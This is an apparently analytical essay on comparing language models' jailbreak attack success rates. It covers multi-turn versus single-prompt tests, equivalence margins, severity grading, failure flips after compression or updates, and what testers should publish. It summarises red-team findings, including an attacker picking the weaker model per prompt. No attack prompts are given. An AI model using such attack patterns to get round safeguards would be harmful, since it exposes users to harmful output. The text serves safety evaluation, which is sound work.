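Most jailbreak benchmarks send one message and score one response, but an attacker can reply to a refusal and try again in the same conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models.

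The two tests put the models in different orders. The table includes two pairs with nearly equal rates on single prompts.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have no safety reason to prefer Nova 2 Lite to Grok, but Grok failed about eleven times as often in conversations. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode lowered its failure rate to 24.0% on single prompts and 43.5% in conversations, so the result also depends on a setting that the buyer may control.

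The study has several weaknesses as a measure of how safe each model is. Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed, and the analysis uses the existing success labels without rechecking them. Conley and Chang treat attacks as independent when they calculate margins of error, but the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Even if each model had only 97 independent results, the 95% margin of error for its rate would be at most ±10 points, far too small to explain the gap between Grok and Nova 2 Lite.

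We can be less certain that the conversation itself caused the change in order, because the two tests used different attacks, which may also have differed in subject. A cleaner experiment would start both tests from the same requests. Even then, A and B would soon receive different messages, because the attacker adapts to each model's replies. A tester can still compare the models by counting the requests on which the attacker eventually succeeds against only one of them, provided that the limit on turns is the same for both.

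### What to publish

Readers can check these choices only if the tester publishes more than the final rates. The table lists the most useful records for comparing two models.

| Record | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The result of every attempt, by model and prompt | Count disagreements and calculate margins of error |
| Repeated responses to each prompt | Estimate how much disagreement is chance |
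| The judge's version and original ratings, with any human labels | Look for judge errors that affect one model more |
| The request and attack behind each prompt | Allow for groups of related prompts |
| The source of each prompt and the models used to develop or select it | Look for source-model bias |
| The prompts removed and the reason | See whether selection changed the disagreement rate |

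The Measurement Data Bank from Stanford AIMS Lab is a good model for the basic format because it records what each system was asked, how it responded and how the response was scored. Its HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest collections each cover 81 AI systems, enough for 3,240 pairwise comparisons on each benchmark. They also include the judge's intermediate ratings, so readers can check whether two models' rates stay equal under a stricter definition of failure. Other entries are less useful for comparing models. For example, one set of 50 jailbreak prompts covers a single model with and without a defence.

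OpenEval, the archive presented in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, stores the original item separately from the text the model received. For jailbreaks, this would let a reader group all the attacks on one request. OpenEval also stores the model's settings and can hold several scores for one response, such as verdicts from different judges. A shared format also makes results easier to reuse. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes another common repository and fits an item response model to three of its datasets, which came from otherwise incompatible sources.

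Jailbreak results are harder to share than exam results, because the prompts and responses can be harmful. Chang and colleagues published the judge's labels for every prompt, but identified each prompt only by a code and its source, and left out the responses. Readers can use these labels to calculate how often two of the models disagree, but without the responses they can't check whether the judge was right.

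A benchmark that must keep its prompts secret could release the results for each prompt under an anonymous code, with the category of harm and the type of attack. Developers couldn't train on the prompts, and buyers could still see whether models A and B failed on the same ones. Outside reviewers would need confidential access to the prompts and a sample of responses to check that the prompts were valid and the labels correct.

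## What equal rates do and do not show about relative safety

Suppose models A and B each failed on 60 of the same 200 prompts, including 36 on which the other model did not fail. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims about such results from inferential claims, which extend them to new cases, and evaluative claims about which system is better. "Both models failed on 60 of these 200 prompts" is descriptive and needs only a correct count. The other conclusions people draw from equal rates need at least one further premise.

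### "They fail about equally often"

The most modest inference is that A and B would also have similar attack success rates on other prompts of the same kind. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) stresses that a non-significant difference doesn't support this, because the data may be too few or too variable to reveal a real difference.

The claim that models A and B have equal attack success rates needs an equivalence test, in which the 90% interval for the difference must lie within a margin chosen in advance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the two one-sided tests behind this rule. One tests the hypothesis that A's rate is higher than B's by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is lower by at least the margin. The interval lies within the margin when both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level.

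With a margin of 5 points, each test on A and B gives a p-value of 0.12, so the tester can't claim equivalence. If the models had disagreed on only 12 prompts, each p-value would have been about 0.002.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts such a test needs. If *d* is the disagreement rate and *m* the margin, an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two models with truly equal rates requires

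*n* ≈ 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

For A and B, that is about 890 prompts for a margin of 5 points and 5,560 for a margin of 2 points. With a disagreement rate of 6%, the numbers fall to about 150 and 930.

The margin should depend on the decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether safety scores change when software organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. It uses a margin of 2 points, which the researchers considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Four of the 12 comparisons by benchmark passed at that margin. One kind of software had a statistically significant overall effect that was within the margin, so a real difference can be too small to matter for deployment.

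A margin in percentage points works badly for rare failures. Rates of 2% and 6% fall within a 5-point margin, but one model fails three times as often as the other. Drug regulators use ratios instead. In an example from Tomek and colleagues, a generic drug counts as equivalent if the 90% interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The same limits would allow 24% to 37.5% around an attack success rate of 30%, but only 1.6% to 2.5% around a rate of 2%.

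Developers rarely state a margin. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, taken from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin set in advance. Ten came with no number, and the other six came with only a measured result. The claims concern general ability, but a claim of "no loss of safety" needs the same evidence.

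### "They are equally safe in use"

Even if A and B have equal rates on the test, their rates may differ in use, because users and attackers send a different mix of prompts. If the two failure profiles differ on any prompt, A is safer on some mix of the test prompts and B is safer on another.

To prove this, let the gap on each prompt be A's failure probability minus B's. Equal averages mean that the gaps sum to zero. If any gap is not zero, some gaps must therefore be positive and others negative. Let *S* be the sum of the positive gaps, and multiply the weight of the prompts that have them by 1 + *e*, where *e* is any positive number. The weighted sum of all the gaps is then

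0 + *e* × *S* > 0

so A has the higher failure rate. Giving the extra weight to the prompts with negative gaps makes B's rate higher instead. Only two identical failure profiles have equal rates under every mix.

Suppose the 72 disagreements between A and B are consistent and not due to chance. Doubling the weight of the 36 prompts on which only A fails raises the total weight to 236. A's rate becomes (24 + 72) / 236 = 40.7%, and B's becomes 60 / 236 = 25.4%. Doubling the weight of the 36 prompts on which only B fails, instead of A's, swaps the two rates.

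The disagreement rate limits how unusual the mix of prompts has to be, though the proof alone does not. The table shows the gap between the models' attack success rates as the prompts on which only A fails become more common and the other prompts keep the same relative weights.

| Weight of the prompts on which only A fails | Gap with 72 disputed prompts | Gap with 12 disputed prompts |
|---|---|---|
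| 1.5 times | 8 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 times | 15 points | 3 points |
| 5 times | 42 points | 11 points |

Equal attack success rates are more likely to stay close under a different mix of prompts if the models rarely disagree. If their disagreements are entirely due to chance, both models have the same probability of failing on any given prompt, so changing the mix creates no lasting gap between their rates.

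Whether a lopsided mix is realistic depends on what the disputed prompts have in common. If A's 36 are all about self-harm, a counselling service may receive mostly prompts like them. If they are unrelated combinations of request and jailbreak, ordinary users are unlikely to send them disproportionately often, but an attacker who has found them can choose to send only those.

Some models' weak points cluster by subject. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused altered versions of requests they normally refuse at nearly equal rates (95.6% and 94.7%). But GPT-4o stopped refusing 16.0% of the time when the request was for ransomware text and never when it was for malware code. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that three Claude models had weak points in different categories of harm, so which one was safest depended on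 the intended use.

Safety in use also includes how a model handles harmless requests, which an attack success rate does not measure. Models A and B could both fail on 30% of attacks while A refuses 2% of ordinary medical questions and B refuses 20%.

### When some failures do more harm

An attack success rate counts an insulting joke and a working recipe for a poison as one failure each. If severity depended only on the prompt, the proof above would apply with severity as the weight, but severity also depends on the answer. For example, if A and B fail on the same 60 prompts, and 30 of A's answers contain working instructions but only six of B's do, then A is much more dangerous even though their disagreement rate is zero.

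Under the MLCommons rules, a response can fail by treating the harmful act as acceptable or by giving usable help. Two models can therefore have the same attack success rate even if one mostly fails in the first way and the other mostly fails in the second. Maple and colleagues keep the two scores separate so that reviewers can see the difference.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) measured severity in medicine by testing 13 models with attacks hidden in a user's question or in a document the model consulted, and grading the harm in each response from 0 to 4. It compared the share of responses graded 2 or above, the usual kind of attack success rate, with the share graded 3 or above. Attacks in documents produced a larger share of moderate failures than attacks in questions did. Lowering the first rate did not reliably lower the second, so a developer could report a lower attack success rate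 without reducing serious harm.

These rates are uncertain because the judge returned a usable verdict for only 72.8% of the responses, and the main results treat the rest as unsafe. Severity is also hard to judge consistently. For the attacks in documents, the main judge's ranking of the models by serious harm had a correlation of 0.86 with one alternative judge's ranking, but only 0.46 with another's. Human reviewers were also less consistent about severity than about whether a response failed. When nine reviewers scored 40 responses for MLCommons, their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response failed, but 0.54 on how far it treated the act as acceptable and 0.63 on how much it helped.

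Even an attack success rate of zero can hide a serious failure if success is defined too narrowly. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a defence that restricts which tools an AI agent can use. The defence reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but in one episode (2%) the agent reached a high level on a scale of harmful actions by using a different channel. That episode shows that the defence has a gap, though a single case is too little data to estimate how often such failures happen.

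There is no agreed way to weigh a leaked address against instructions for a weapon, so a single severity-weighted score can hide a contestable choice of weights. Reporting severe failures separately avoids that problem but is less precise. If two models each have six severe failures on the same 200 prompts, with none in common, the difference between their severe-failure rates has a 90% margin of ±2.8 points, almost as large as the 3% rate itself.

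### "One can replace the other"

A buyer who switches from A to B keeps the same attack success rate but replaces 36 failures with 36 others. B fails on 36 of the 140 prompts that A answered safely, or 26%. Researchers who study software updates call such cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong.

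To treat the models as interchangeable, the buyer needs evidence that they disagree with each other no more often than each disagrees with itself on repeated runs of the same prompt. Their results on harmless requests and on severe failures must also be similar.

### "The new version brought no new failures"

Updating or compressing a model also replaces one model with another. An unchanged attack success rate only shows that the new version has about as many new failures as fixed ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) made this point about the accuracy of compressed models by counting "flips", the answers that change after compression. For most of the methods, tasks and models tested, accuracy changed by no more than 1%, but almost every method changed a significant share of the answers.

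Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Full updates can change much more. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 exam questions to Qwen 2.5 7B and its successor Qwen3 8B, with ten responses to each question. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. By Cacioli's measure, the new model was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. It did worse in law and better in the other three subjects.

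That measure is too lenient for some questions. It uses the same estimate of noise for every question, so a shift of two responses in ten counts as reliable. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten responses will differ by at least two correct responses about half the time. Most of the changes were far larger, though. On half of the changed questions, the number of correct responses out of ten rose or fell by at least nine.

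For safety, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, sent 520 harmful requests to small models before and after 4-bit compression. Their percentages imply the following counts for four of the eight models:

| Model | Change in share not refused | Requests newly answered | Requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
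| TinyLlama 1.1B | −1.2 points | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −1.0 points | 11 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.4 points | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +6.2 points | 62 | 30 |

The compressed Qwen refused slightly more often overall, but it answered 11 requests that the original had refused. Not all of these answers were harmful. Across the eight models, the refusal rate fell by an average of 4.7 points, but Abbas and colleagues estimate from human labels that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points.

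Changes in a model's writing style can also look like new safety failures. Abbas and colleagues' first detector searched the start of each response for 30 refusal phrases. It missed refusals from one model family because they contained curly apostrophes, and it missed other refusals because they came after a long preamble. With this detector, a model could appear less safe after an update that changed only its punctuation.

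Developers also have to check each compressed copy of a model separately, because one copy's results are a poor guide to another's. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made Qwen 2.5 3B continue harmful replies more often (by 6.2 points) when the first words were supplied. It made Llama 3.2 3B comply with ordinary jailbreak prompts less often (by 10.3 points), but also refuse more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Another popular 4-bit format changed neither model's rate significantly.

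It is difficult to predict which prompts a model will answer worse after an update. Sheng and Lu tried signals such as the model's confidence and how far the two versions' word probabilities differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best for every update. They suggest sending requests at risk of a worse answer back to the old model. However, they tested only general ability, and some of their coding results depend on as few as ten negative flips, cases where the old model was right and the new one was wrong.

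A direct check is more dependable. The developer reruns the prompts that the old version handled safely and collects several responses from each version, because some of the old version's safe answers happened by chance. Even if the new version does no worse, the result applies only to the prompts tested.

### "A fix for one protects the other"

Suppose A's developer trains it to refuse the 60 prompts it failed on, and the training works perfectly on those prompts and changes nothing else. A's attack success rate on the test falls to zero. If B's developer trains B on the same 60 prompts with the same success, B's rate falls only to 18%, because 36 of B's failures were on other prompts.

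A fix can transfer better if it addresses a cause the models share, such as a disguise that works on both. Models that differ only in their training run have a fairly large overlap in weaknesses. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the prompts that most often broke one model broke the other only about 7% less often. Models from different companies may share less. The claim therefore needs a test of B with the fix in place, including new prompts of the same type and harmless prompts that resemble them.

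### Using both models

A company could send each request to both A and B and release an answer only if neither refuses. A harmful answer then gets through on the 24 prompts where both fail, or 12%. If a service instead lets each user choose a model, an attacker who knows which prompts work on which model can succeed on the 96 prompts where at least one fails, or 48%.

| Arrangement | A and B | Possible range at 30% |
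|---|---|---|
| Each request goes to one model at random | 30% | 30% |
| An answer needs both models to comply | 12% | 0% to 30% |
| An attacker picks the weaker model for each prompt | 48% | 30% to 60% |

The last two rates always add up to twice the shared attack success rate, here 60%, because each prompt on which both models fail counts toward both rates. The first arrangement depends only on the average, so it's the only case in the table where equal rates tell the company all it needs to know.

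Requiring both models to comply can also increase refusals of harmless requests. If each model refuses 10% of them, the combination refuses between 10% and 20%. The 12% rate is also not necessarily evidence that a second model helps. If A and B were two runs of one model that fails 40% of the time on 150 prompts, running that model twice would have the same effect for the price of one licence. If A always gives the same result on a given prompt, a second run of A leaves the rate at 30%, and the whole improvement comes from B. In either case, an attacker who can retry will succeed more often than these figures indicate.

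### When the average is enough

Despite these limits, the attack success rate is often the right number to use. If the test mix matches the expected use and the failures do similar harm, the total harm from a given number of attacks depends on the average success rate, not on which attacks succeed. A service that expects 10,000 such attacks a month can expect about 3,000 harmful answers from either A or B.

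Many decisions also depend on a threshold rather than a comparison. A buyer who rejects any model that fails on more than 40% of a standard test doesn't need to know how many failures A and B share. Both models pass, since the 95% interval for each runs from about 24% to 36%.

The average is also much more precise than the results for individual categories. MLCommons uses 24 plain requests per category. At a 30% failure rate, one model's result on 24 independent prompts has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. If a tester compares two identical models in 11 such categories, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 43% chance of finding at least one spurious difference. Comparisons by category can therefore mislead too, unless the tester chooses the categories in advance or confirms the differences with new responses.

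MLCommons mainly reports grades. It divides each model's failure rate by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Two models can both be "Good" even if one fails almost three times as often as the other, so equal grades are weaker evidence of equal safety than equal rates are.

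Maple and colleagues defend relative grades partly because comparing models offsets some of the errors that the judge makes on every model. If the judge misses the same share of each model's harmful responses, those misses cancel out of the ratio, but false alarms don't. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A model with a true rate of 5% and a reference model with a true rate of 10% would have measured rates of 14% and 18%. The measured ratio would be 0.78 instead of 0.50, lowering the model's grade from "Very Good" to "Good".

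The average rise in unsafe responses under attack was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark and 7.57 in the current one. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller rise as proof that models are safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### Wording a result

Singh recommends that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should state a margin, run a paired test at that margin, report how many individual results changed, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for every item. A jailbreak comparison should also cover chance, judge errors and severity. A short report could follow this template:

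> Models A and B each gave [number] responses to each of [number] prompts from [source], under [settings]. [Judge] marked [x]% of A's responses and [y]% of B's as failures. The difference was [z] points, with a 90% interval of [range]. The margin for treating the rates as equal, chosen in advance, was [m] points. The models gave different results on [d]% of prompts, while two runs of A differed on [s]% and two runs of B on [t]%. Severe failures made up [u]% of A's responses and [v]% of B's. On human-labelled samples, the judge's error rates were [rates] for A and [rates] for B. These results apply to [type of use].

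With the information available about A and B, an accurate version would be:

On 200 prompts, models A and B both had an attack success rate of 30%. The 90% interval for the difference was −7 to +7 points, which extends beyond the 5-point margin the testers chose in advance, so the test does not show that the rates are equivalent. The models had different results on 72 prompts, and each failed alone on 36 of them. The testers collected only one response per prompt from each model and did not grade the severity of the failures or check the judge's accuracy on each model, so they cannot say whether the models have different weak points or which is safer for a particular use.
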